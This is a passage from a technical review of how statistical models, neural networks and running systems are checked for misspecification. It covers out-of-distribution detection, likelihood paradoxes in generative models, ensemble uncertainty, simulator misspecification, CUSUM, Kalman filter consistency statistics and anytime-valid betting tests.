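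Liu and colleagues decide whether a difference in predictions is large enough to matter by simulating new data sets from the fitted model. They compute both posteriors for each data set to see how much the predictions differ when the model is right. They tried this on three simple regressions, including a straight line fitted to data with an added curve. In each case, a wrong model produced a difference far larger than would arise by chance in the simulations, while a correct model produced an unremarkable one.

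As the amount of data in one of the regressions increased from 100 to 10,000 points, the difference expected by chance shrank, but the difference caused by the fault stayed about the same, so the fault became easier to detect. Adding parameters had the opposite effect. With 50 parameters, the test still rejected a wrong model, but by a smaller margin than with 5. These results come from individual data sets, so they don't establish how often the test would succeed.

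Liu and colleagues' more realistic example uses simulated earthquake-style measurements to map how fast waves travel underground, with 16 sensors, 256 travel times and 441 unknown speeds. Repeating the calculation for many simulated data sets would have taken too long, so they compared the two maps by eye. The maps were almost identical when the model had the right sensor positions. When it had the wrong ones, the maps were clearly different and the standard posterior was overconfident near the sensors. Producing both maps took about twice as much computing as producing one.

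Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, instead compare how uncertain the two posteriors are. They create perhaps 50 or 100 new data sets by drawing observations at random from the real one, with repeats allowed. They fit the model to each and average the posteriors. The variance of this "bagged" posterior, v*, includes both the model's own uncertainty and the amount by which its estimate varies from one resampled data set to another. If the model is right, these two parts are about equal, so v* should be about twice the ordinary posterior variance, v. In large samples, their mismatch index works out as

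I = 1 − 2v / v*

An index near 0 gives no sign of a problem, a positive value means the ordinary posterior is overconfident, and a negative value means it is underconfident. If v* is smaller than v, the index is undefined, which suggests either a severe mismatch or a posterior too oddly shaped for the formula.

For 100 readings at −5 and +5, v is 0.01 and v* is about 0.26, so the index is 0.92, close to its maximum of 1. For the coin, the index is about −0.01, because drawing tosses at random destroys their order and the resampled data sets look just like those from an ordinary fair coin. In simulated regressions with 50 observations, Huggins and Miller found the index useful for detecting both a wrong form of relation and a badly chosen prior. But the index measures only whether the posterior for a given quantity has the right width, which a wrong model can get right by accident.

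### Testing the computation

Most models are too complicated for their posterior to be computed exactly, so software approximates it, and the software can be wrong. Simulation-based calibration checks for errors in the software, not in the model, though it relies on the same fact about posterior draws as Covington and Miller's method. The tester draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates data from it, and runs the software on those data to get a posterior. After many repetitions, the posteriors should average out to the prior. If they don't, the software has an error, because the data were simulated from the model itself.

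The procedure cannot show that the model is wrong, because it never uses the real data. The coin model has an exact formula for its posterior, so a correct program would pass however strangely the real coin behaved. The proofs of correctness that Smith discussed have the same limitation. The procedure is still worth running before checking the model against real data, because a faulty program can make a sound model fail that check.

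### What to conclude from a pass or a failure

A failed check shows that the real data would be surprising if the model, including its prior, were right and the software worked, but finding the cause takes further tests. Covington and Miller give an example using a survey that asked 1,760 adolescents up to six times whether they smoked regularly. They decided in advance to allow at most two rounds of checking, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm. This partly answers Kruschke's complaint that an analyst who keeps devising new test statistics can reject even a true model.

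Covington and Miller's first model gave each person a fixed tendency to smoke and ignored everything else. They found that its u-values depended on the survey round (p = 1.7 × 10⁻⁷) and on whether the person's parents smoked (p = 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹), but found no dependence on sex. Adding survey round and parental smoking to the model removed those problems. A new test then showed that people's remaining tendencies did not follow the normal distribution that the model assumed (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁷). A third model allowed two groups of people with different typical tendencies, and the p-value rose to 0.78. Almost no one in one group smoked regularly during the study.

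The checks were informative partly because the survey had asked about parents. Without those answers, the tests could not have identified parental smoking as the missing factor. Each failure led to a better model. Gelman and colleagues regard seriously flawed models as unavoidable steps towards useful ones, so an early failure is no reason to give up on a problem.

A pass is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on whether the check could have detected a fault that mattered. The coin's perfect score on heads, for example, is almost no evidence. A model that passes a good check may still fail later, because the check covers only the conditions the data came from. Gelman and colleagues mention that a straight line may fit well at first and then fit poorly when data arrive from new conditions.

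With enough data, even a good check will reject practically every model. Suppose a coin has a 50.5% chance of repeating its last result, while the coin model puts that chance at 50%. Over n tosses, the number of switches will fall short of the model's prediction by about 0.005n on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.5√n. The shortfall is therefore about 0.01√n standard deviations. This is 0.1 after 100 tosses, which is too small to notice, 1 after 10,000, and 10 after a million, which is enough to reject the model beyond reasonable doubt. The model's forecast for the next toss is off by the same half a percentage point in all three cases.

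No real process matches a simple model exactly, so a tiny p-value from a huge data set often reflects only the size of the data set. Li and Huggins therefore suggest that a check that overlooks small deviations may sometimes be better. The analyst also needs to know how large the fault is in units that matter for the decision. If a coin repeats its last result 50.5% of the time, a football referee can safely ignore the bias, but a gambler who bet a dollar at even odds on a repeat in each of a million tosses could expect to win about $10,000.

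## Neural networks given inputs unlike their training data

A model check works only if the model predicts what the data should look like. An ordinary image classifier does not predict what images should look like; it learns p(y | x), the probability of each label y given an image x. It computes these probabilities for any image, so a network trained to tell cats from dogs will divide 100% between "cat" and "dog" even for a photograph of a pizza. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if the training data contained nothing of its kind. Most detectors for such inputs reuse something the network already computes, and the simplest use its confidence.

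### Confidence far from the data

A classifier with two classes computes a raw score, or logit, z, and converts it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the simplest such classifier, z is a weighted sum of the input values, so multiplying every input by ten also multiplies the logit by ten. Suppose the inputs are a patient's blood measurements and the logit is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. If we multiply every measurement by ten, the logit becomes 20 and the calculated chance of error falls from 12% to about 2 in a billion, even if no patient in the training data had values anywhere near the larger ones.

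Deep networks behave much the same way. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits change linearly with the input. If we keep scaling up an input, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps growing, so the confidence approaches 100%. This happens for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the network's weights. Temperature scaling does not prevent it, because if we divide the logits by ten, scaling the input about ten times further produces the same confidence.

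The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Not all classifiers have this fault. A radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from its training data. Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to give all classes equal probabilities on images of noise. This made the networks less confident on noise and on unrelated sets of real images, while their accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

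### Detectors built on a classifier

Inputs can cause problems even when they differ only slightly from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that a confidence score measures whether the network is unsure which of its known labels to assign. The score can therefore be low for a familiar kind of image that is hard to label, and high for an unfamiliar kind that is easy to label.

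Low confidence is an unreliable sign that an input is foreign, meaning unlike the network's training data, because a network can also be unsure about familiar inputs. For example, some photographs in ImageNet, a standard training set, show several objects, so more than one label is right. A detector's usual score, the AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a random foreign input as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors based on confidence scored only about 0.6 at separating these ambiguous photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of images from outside ImageNet's classes. On pictures of striped textures, they did no better than guessing. Across 14 networks, detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of foreign ones on average.

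The results were worse for a text classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With the same setting, the detectors accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other data sets. But one of these, SNLI, has the same task and the same three labels, so accepting its examples may be harmless if the classifier labels them correctly.

A second type of detector looks at the network's internal features, the list of numbers f(x) that its last layer turns into logits. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

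d(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature list for class c in the training data, and Σ describes how the features vary together within classes. The method assumes that each class forms a cluster and that foreign inputs fall outside all of them. But training doesn't push a network to learn features that its task doesn't require. When Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize only airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the AUROC for detecting dogs was 0.537.

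Even when the features contain the difference, the detector has to use the ones that matter. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the experimenters needed the foreign images to choose those combinations, and the best choice for one foreign set made detection worse on others. Analysts checking a statistical model have the same problem when they choose a test statistic without knowing what is wrong with the model.

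Larger networks and more varied training data help, but slowly. Li and colleagues tested 54 networks of nine designs. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images to estimate how well any detector using those features could do. Even with features from the largest network, which had learned from images across the internet, the classifier had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because their classifier could only draw a flat boundary and a more flexible one might separate the images better. But a detector in use would not have the foreign images to train on.

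One remedy is to include foreign examples in training. Outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure about a chosen set of foreign images. This improved the detection of most kinds of new object, though not of handwritten digits. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar objects, which the network should still have recognized. Adding an "anything else" class had similar limits. One network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the foreign examples. It later recognized bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice.

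Whether an alarm is useful depends on what has changed. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its doctors want a classifier that still works on the new images, and designers deliberately make networks insensitive to such changes. If a new disease appears, the classifier should raise an alarm, because none of its labels is right. Li and colleagues advise deciding whether the goal is to keep working despite a change or to detect it before choosing a method. Their results show that detectors built on a classifier offer no general guarantee, but one can still be useful if its users have tested it on the changes they expect.

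### House numbers that look likelier than the training images

A generative model learns p(x), the distribution of the inputs, which the classifier does not, so designers could seemingly use it to reject any input with a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a generative network called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN.

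The network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a more likely image. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, and a typical house number had a probability density around 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high as a typical photograph. The same pattern appeared with two other kinds of generative network and with other pairs of data sets. But a network trained on house numbers assigned the lower likelihood to CIFAR-10.

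Part of the explanation is that the region where probability density is highest can contain very little of the total probability. Suppose that 3,072 numbers are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest where all of them are zero, about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as high as at a typical draw. But random draws nearly always lie about 55 units from that point, because the region close to it has so little volume. A list of zeros would therefore be very surprising, even though it has the highest possible likelihood.

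*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to images. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume. Simple images vary in fewer independent directions than complex ones, so they can occupy a region with high density but almost no volume. This would explain why a network trained on complex photographs never generates the simple images to which it assigns high likelihood, and why a network trained on simple images doesn't assign high likelihood to complex ones. The paper's detector accepts an image only if its likelihood is high and the learned density around it extends in enough directions. It matched or beat the best previous detectors that used the same generative networks.

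This account doesn't explain why training raises the density the network assigns to images outside its training set. Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such networks mainly learn relationships between neighbouring pixels, which simple images from other sources may share with the training images.

A two-sided model check would treat an unusually high likelihood as a warning too. That should work for the house numbers, whose likelihoods are far outside the usual range. It would work less well where the difference is small, as Nalisnick and colleagues found it to be when they gave CIFAR-10 images to a network trained on ImageNet.

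The difficulty would remain even if the network had learned the distribution perfectly. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that densities depend on how we record the data. If a quantity x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its density is the same at 0.1 and 0.9. If we record x² instead, the density is nine times as high when x is 0.1 as when x is 0.9, although the quantity itself hasn't changed. A rule that rejects inputs with low density therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of how to record them.

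The choice of units does not matter if we compare two densities. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is foreign depend on p(x | foreign)/p(x), and a change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor. This comparison requires some idea of what foreign inputs look like. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar data follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and foreign data follow one centred on 2. The correct model of the familiar data treats −2 and +2 as equally unusual, although a foreign point is much more likely to be at +2. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would be a better detector, because it gives lower densities to points further to the right. In the old dispute over whether doubt needs a rival model, this suggests that a low likelihood can be grounds for suspicion without one, but that we need a rival model to tell which kinds of unusual input matter.

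These failures seem to be less common outside raw images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested likelihood on 47 tabular data sets. It had an average AUROC of 0.86, the highest of the 14 methods compared. They attribute this to the small number of columns, usually under 100, and the weaker correlations between them. But they chose each method's settings to maximize its average AUROC on these same data sets, which requires knowing the anomalies in advance. They also count a result as paradoxical only if most rival methods do clearly better, which excludes data sets on which nearly every method fails.

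Recent fixes for likelihood-based detection on images often use extra information. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, disturbs each image before computing its likelihood, and does so more strongly the less the image resembles a stored set of familiar images. Familiar images then tend to get higher likelihoods, as intended. The method still works when the generative network receives only noise instead of the image, which suggests that most of its ability to detect unfamiliar images comes from the comparison with the stored set. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead judges inputs in batches, which can reveal patterns that no single input shows, and uses the likelihoods computed throughout the generative model, not just the final one.

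### Agreement among networks

An ensemble can also serve as a detector, on the assumption that networks trained from different starting points agree where the data settle the answer and disagree elsewhere. The usual measure of disagreement is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Suppose that two networks know only cats and trucks and receive a photograph of a dog. If one gives 95% to "cat" and the other gives 95% to "truck", their average is 50% each, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the disagreement is 0.71 bits. But if both give 95% to "cat", the disagreement is zero and the remaining 0.29 bits count as randomness in the world.

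Two networks trained on the same photographs of cats and trucks are quite likely to both label a dog a cat, because the features that separate cats from trucks make a dog look like a cat. Disagreement between networks is thus another form of within-model uncertainty. The networks have different parameters but share their training data, labels and usually their design, so adding more of them does not expose an error they all make.

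Li and colleagues add that uncertainty about a network's parameters shrinks as it trains on more familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as different from that data. They put a Bayesian posterior on the last layer of a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and the network got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until it did little better than a network with a single set of parameters.

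This argument is weaker against ensembles, because separately trained networks can still differ however much data they see. According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), ensembles measure the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from randomness in training, and this appears to be the largest part, which would explain why ensembles work well. Jiménez and colleagues reply that ensembles leave out how the networks would have differed with another sample of training data. Neither part includes an error that all the networks would make.

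For language models, it is now possible to estimate how large the shared error is. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measure loss, the penalty for giving a low probability to the text that actually comes next. Let L be the average loss of the members, L_pool the loss of their combined prediction, and E the loss that even perfect predictions would have. Then

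L − E = (L − L_pool) + (L_pool − E)

The first term on the right is the error that pooling removes, which shows up as disagreement. The second is the error that remains after pooling, which disagreement does not reveal.

Both parts shrink as language models get larger, but the hidden part shrinks faster. In the Pythia family, a tenfold increase in size reduces the visible part by about 37% and the hidden part by about 48%, according to the fitted curves. Disagreement within an ensemble therefore reveals a larger share of the error when the models are larger. The size of that share is uncertain because nobody can observe E directly.

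Ensemble members also disagreed more, on average, on specialized material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they disagree on the particular answers they get wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that members are less diverse if they are trained separately only near the end. This is a problem for the ensembles that need the least compute, whose members are slightly adjusted copies of a single trained language model.

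A doctoral thesis by Miani (2026), *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, argues for modelling uncertainty about a network's parameters and offers a way to calculate it for large networks. The method searches for changes to the parameters that barely affect predictions on the training data. If such changes would alter the prediction for a new input, the training data did not determine that prediction. A large network usually has more parameters than its data can determine, so this uncertainty may not disappear as the data grow. Miani reports better calibration and better detection of inputs unlike the training data than several established methods. But the altered networks still share one design and one training set, and the method cannot flag an answer as uncertain if they all give it.

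### Networks trained to output their own uncertainty

Training several networks takes a lot of computation, so some researchers train one network to output a distribution over possible probabilities. For a coin, it might output a Beta distribution for the chance of heads, wide if there is little evidence about the coin and narrow if there is a lot. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs et al., 2022) showed that it is hard to learn such a distribution by minimizing prediction error.

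A network could describe a coin's chance of heads with a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which spreads its weight evenly over all possible chances, or a Beta(100, 100), which puts nearly all of it close to one half. Both predict heads with probability one half, so they get the same score whether the coin lands heads or tails, and the network cannot learn from tosses which width to output. Training could instead score each possible chance of heads separately and average the scores, but the best output would then be a single value with no width, even after very few tosses.

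Designers add a term to the training objective that favours wider distributions, and the strength of this term largely determines the result. Jiménez and colleagues conclude from this research that the resulting uncertainty figures are meaningful only relative to each other. A network might correctly rank one input as less familiar than another even though its figures can't be used as probabilities of error. A measure of ignorance should at least fall as data accumulate, but *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) adds that such methods often fail to become more certain.

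Some researchers think the remedy is to give up single probabilities. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that one distribution cannot fully express ignorance and recommends alternatives such as credal sets, which are sets of distributions. A network could then output "between 20% and 90%" instead of 55%, which distinguishes ignorance from a known even chance. However, someone still has to decide which distributions the set may contain. If every distribution in the set treats a coin's tosses as independent, even a very wide set leaves out the possibility that the results come in blocks.

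### When the simulator is wrong

Scientists increasingly use neural networks to fit models that exist only as simulation programs. For example, a program can simulate an epidemic even when nobody can write down the probability of a given set of case counts. The analyst trains two networks on many data sets simulated from the prior. A summary network compresses each data set into a short list of numbers, and an inference network turns that list into a posterior for the parameters. Once trained, the networks can analyze a new data set almost instantly.

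When a neural network is trained only on simulated data, any fault in the simulator makes real data unlike its training data. Schmitt and colleagues showed this in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, using a model of how long people take to make simple decisions. They replaced 10% of the reaction times with very fast guesses, which the simulator did not include, and compared the network's posterior with one from a slower standard method. The median gap between the two rose from 0.25 to 2.66, and nothing in the network's output indicated a problem. The slower method also used a model without fast guesses, so the gap measures only the extra error from the network.

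Their detector compares real and simulated summaries using the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = E[κ(u, u′)] + E[κ(v, v′)] − 2 E[κ(u, v)]

Here u and u′ are independent summaries of real data, v and v′ are independent summaries of simulated data, and E means an average. The kernel κ is a function that measures how similar two summaries are. A typical kernel equals 1 for identical summaries and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the real summaries form one tight cluster and the simulated summaries form another far away, MMD² is about 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. With a suitable kernel, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

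An extra term in the training loss encourages the summaries of simulated data to follow a standard normal distribution, which makes departures easier to see. Comparing the summaries of observed and simulated data is a prior predictive check with a learned test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the summaries. The check rejects the simulator if the MMD is larger than for 95% of simulated data sets.

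In the reaction-time experiment, fast guesses raised the MMD from 0.45 to 2.68. Very slow responses raised it only to 1.18 and did less damage to the posterior. In another experiment, the networks learned to infer the style of handwritten digits from 0 to 4. The MMD was 0.02 for new examples of those digits and between 3.5 and 5.7 for the digits 5 to 9. But a higher MMD didn't always mean a larger error, since the digit 9 had the highest MMD of those five and the smallest typical error.

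A learned statistic can also miss a fault. In their simplest experiment, Schmitt and colleagues had the networks estimate two averages. With two summary numbers, which are enough for that task, the detector detected a wrong prior but not a wrong noise level. The summary could leave out the noise level, just as the average of the readings at −5 and +5 left out their spread. With four summary numbers, the detector also detected the wrong noise level, but the error distorted the estimates more. An analyst may therefore have to choose between a network that misses a fault and one that makes it detectable but gives estimates more easily distorted by it.

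Schmitt and colleagues also tested a model of the first months of COVID-19 in Germany. They used simulated outbreaks to check whether the detector could tell if the model lacked one of its parts. It nearly always could when given five outbreaks, but with only one it detected a missing stage of infection just 63% of the time. Germany's real case numbers from March and April 2020 passed the test, and they concluded that the model was well specified for that period. This seems too confident, since the real data covered only one outbreak and a model without that stage would have passed more than a third of the time.

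The choice of distance also matters. Le Mailloux, Bastide and colleagues (2025), in *Goodness of Fit for Bayesian Generative Models with Applications in Population Genetics*, compare the density of simulated data around the real data set with the density around its nearest simulated neighbours. A ratio of 3 means that the simulated data are a third as dense around the real data set as around those neighbours. This ratio can reveal a misfit that plain distance misses when simulations are dense in some places and sparse in others. The researchers use one version before fitting, to discard unsuitable theories of human ancestry with little computation, and another after fitting, on held-out data.

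Robust neural posterior estimation, which Ward and colleagues proposed in 2022, tries to correct the inference as well as detect the fault. It treats the observed summaries, y, as a distorted version of some summaries, x, that the simulator could have produced. One network learns which summaries the simulator tends to produce, and another learns the posterior for each. The method then samples plausible values of x and averages their posteriors:

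p(θ | y) = ∫ p(θ | x) p(x | y) dx

A summary that needs a large correction is a clue to what the simulator gets wrong. One test case, a model of tumour tissue, used the counts of two types of cell and the distances between them as summaries. If dead tissue has made the distances unlike any in the simulations, the method can discount them and rely more on the counts.

According to Le Mailloux and colleagues, this gave more reliable posteriors than methods that treat the simulator as perfect. It is slower because it has to sample again for each data set. Schmitt and colleagues mention a study of more than a million data sets for which a similar sampling method would have taken years. They suggest running their detector first and using a slower method only on the data sets it flags. The correction also depends on a guess about how reality distorts the summaries, and it can work only on what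 the summaries contain, so it would have nothing to correct if given only the average of the readings at −5 and +5.

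## Monitoring a running system by its prediction errors

The detectors for neural networks mostly judge one input or one data set at a time. A system that keeps running can also gather evidence by predicting what it will observe next and comparing that with what happens. The difference is its prediction error. One large error may be due to chance, but repeated small errors in the same direction are hard to explain if the model is right. A monitor has to add up this evidence fast enough to be useful, without raising an alarm at every run of chance errors.

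### Adding up small errors

The statistician E. S. Page published a simple way to do this in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. A software manual, SAS's *XCHART Statement*, gives the rule as

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

with S₀ = 0 and an alarm as soon as S_t > h. Here z_t is the distance of the latest reading from its expected value, in standard deviations. The allowance k comes off every reading, so ordinary fluctuations tend to pull the sum back to zero. A second sum, which adds −z_t − k instead, detects shifts in the other direction.

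Suppose that k is 0.5 and h is 5, and that after four normal readings the true average rises by 1.5 standard deviations.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_t | 0.3 | −1.1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| S_t | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The alarm comes at the tenth reading, the sixth after the change. No reading is more than 2.1 standard deviations from its expected value, so an alarm triggered only by a single reading beyond three standard deviations would have missed the shift.

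Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives δ/2 as the best choice of k for detecting a shift of size δ. If the errors are normally distributed, each reading adds δ(z_t − δ/2) to the log-likelihood ratio of a model with the shift to the original model. The CUSUM therefore resembles the comparison Ba's agent makes between its current model and a rival, except that it restarts from zero whenever the accumulated evidence favours the original. It also needs a rival, but one as vague as the same model with a different average error is enough.

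Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection. If the errors are independent and normal and k is 0.5, raising h from 4 to 5 lengthens the average wait for a false alarm from about 340 readings to about 930. The average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation rises only from about 8 readings to 10. How much a delay matters depends on the system. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection (2021)* points out that a delay of 60 readings means two months if they arrive daily and one second if they arrive 60 times a second. Smriti Prathapan, a research fellow at the US Food and Drug Administration, has presented a CUSUM tool for monitoring deployed medical AI. Users enter how many false alarms they can accept, and the tool calculates the settings and the expected delay in detecting a drift in the AI's performance.

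Like any model check, a CUSUM detects only faults that affect the quantity it adds up. One that scored heads as +1 and tails as −1 would never detect that a coin was strictly alternating between them.

### Are the errors as large as they should be?

Engineers who track aircraft or drones often use a Kalman filter, a program that estimates position and velocity from noisy measurements. At each step it predicts the next measurement, compares it with the actual one, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the actual measurement. It also calculates how large its prediction errors should be, given the sensor's noise and the uncertainty of its estimate, so engineers can check whether the actual errors are that large.

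The usual statistic is the normalized innovation squared, or NIS, "innovation" being the engineers' word for a prediction error:

NIS = νᵀ V⁻¹ ν

ν is the list of prediction errors at one step, and V is the filter's estimate of how much they should vary. For a single measurement, the NIS is the squared error divided by the predicted variance. If the filter predicts a standard deviation of 2 metres and the error is 6 metres, the NIS is 9. If the model is right, the average NIS equals the number of quantities measured at each step. A higher average means the filter underestimates its errors, and a lower average means it overestimates them.

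A related statistic, the normalized estimation error squared (NEES), applies the same comparison to the filter's estimates of position and velocity. Computing it requires the true position, which engineers usually have only in simulations and special trials. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization (2023)* notes that the NIS depends only on the observations.

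The NIS and the NEES can disagree badly. Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel (2026) simulated a system that tracks a drone by the phone signals it reflects, in *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals*. The NIS averaged 0.55 when it should have been 3, which suggests that the filter greatly overestimated its errors. But the NEES averaged 23.29 when it should have been 4, so the squared errors in the estimates were nearly six times as large as the filter's own figures implied.

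One reason was that the range measurements were consistently off by about 8 metres, and varied around that error by only 2.3 metres. The filter's estimate took on the same bias, so each new measurement fell close to the prediction and the filter's estimated uncertainty shrank. The filter also assumed that the drone stayed at a fixed height, and could not represent its true motion well. Adjusting the assumed sensor noise would not have helped, because any change that brought the NEES closer to its proper value would have pushed the NIS further from its own. In a real flight, the engineers would have had only the NIS, which was reassuring.

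Gurung and colleagues then gave the filter a way to estimate height, using either a second transmitter or a receiver that also measures vertical angles. Each change cut the spread of the final height estimates over five runs from 12.7 metres to 0.2 metres. With the second transmitter, the estimates averaged 55.3 metres for a drone flying at 55 metres. With the new receiver, they were about 6 metres off despite the same small spread.

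Filters often discard measurements that look implausible, which protects against stray signals but can also hide errors in the model. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Barak Or, 2025) shows that the remaining prediction errors are then too small on average, even if the model is perfect. For example, consider a filter that measures one quantity and rejects anything more than two standard deviations from its prediction. If the model is right, the average NIS of the accepted measurements is 0.77 instead of 1. If the errors are twice as large as the model predicts, the average should be 4, but among the accepted measurements it is about 1.16, which looks almost ideal. The fault still shows up in the rejection rate, which is about 32% instead of 5%.

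Some systems use the NIS to adjust their noise settings automatically, which can make things worse. If such a system compared an average of 0.77 with an expected value of 1, it would lower its noise estimate and then reject more good measurements. To avoid this, Or recommends comparing the average with the value expected after rejection. Choosing the closest of several possible measurements, another common step in tracking, shrinks the prediction errors further.

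### Betting against the model

A monitor that runs an ordinary significance test after every observation will eventually raise a false alarm, because each test is another chance for one. Scientists have the same problem when they check their results and then decide whether to collect more data. In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to doing this, according to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022). The paper reviews a family of tests that remain valid however often someone looks at the data.

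These tests work like a betting game in which a gambler called Skeptic starts with $1 and bets on each new observation at odds that would be fair if the model were right. Suppose the model is that a coin is fair, and Skeptic always bets half her money that the next toss will match the last one. A win multiplies her money by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. These factors average to 1, so she cannot expect to profit if the coin is fair. If she becomes rich anyway, that is evidence against the model.

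The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if the model is right,

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The limit covers the whole game, even if it never ends. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests (2025)* states that in a sequence of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half. For the customary α of 0.05, Skeptic has to reach $20, a threshold that *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game (2026)* uses to test models of nerve-cell activity. If the coin keeps landing heads, Skeptic passes $20 after eight bets, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. Ba used the same inequality to show that a rival model is unlikely to displace one that predicts correctly.

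A run of heads is evidence against a fair coin, but not against a coin with an unknown chance θ of heads. To test all such coins at once, Skeptic needs a bet that makes no profit on average, whatever θ is. If the bet multiplies her wealth by a after heads and by b after tails, then θa + (1 − θ)b must be at most 1 for every θ between 0 and 1. Both a and b must therefore be at most 1, so she can never make money. Ramdas and colleagues describe two ways around this problem. Skeptic can ignore part of the data, or she can play a separate game against each value of θ and count only her wealth in the worst one.

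The second approach works well for the fifty heads followed by fifty tails, but only if Skeptic's bets amount to a suitable rival model. Suppose that in every game she bets according to the flexible model described earlier, in which each toss depends on the one before. During the fifty heads, her lowest wealth across the games stays below $1, because the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads predicts better than her model does. By the fourth tail, no value of θ fits the results well, and her lowest wealth is about $76. After all 100 tosses, it is about $5 × 10²⁴.

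The gambler's wealth can also fall so low that the test is slow to detect a change. Over 100 tosses of a fair coin, a gambler who stakes half her money on each toss repeating the last typically loses almost everything. If the coin then stuck on one side, she would need about 43 successful bets to reach $20, instead of the eight she would have needed at the start. A CUSUM avoids this by never falling below zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. Newer methods start an additional bet at every step, so they react quickly while limiting how often false alarms occur.

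### Robots that predict what they will sense

A robot's model of its surroundings is often a neural network, called a world model, trained to predict the robot's next observation from its current state and action. Designers use world models to train the robot's controller and usually discard them afterwards. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) kept theirs running after training. At every step, the world model predicted the next 16 steps, and they later averaged the absolute differences between these predictions and what the robot had observed.

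The experiments used DreamerV3, a learning method that trains a world model and a controller together. One simulation increased gravity by 50% after a figure had learned to walk normally. The figure fell to its knees and kept tripping as it tried to get up, and the prediction error rose with each fall. Another simulation tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow while the arm was holding a ball in place. The error was concentrated in the elbow's rotation and in the fingertip sensors, where the ball was now bouncing.

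Domberg and Schildbach also flew a real 600-gram quadcopter around the corners of a square and hit it with a broomstick. The prediction error was higher than in simulation even before the blow, but it peaked clearly on impact and returned to its previous level once the drone steadied.

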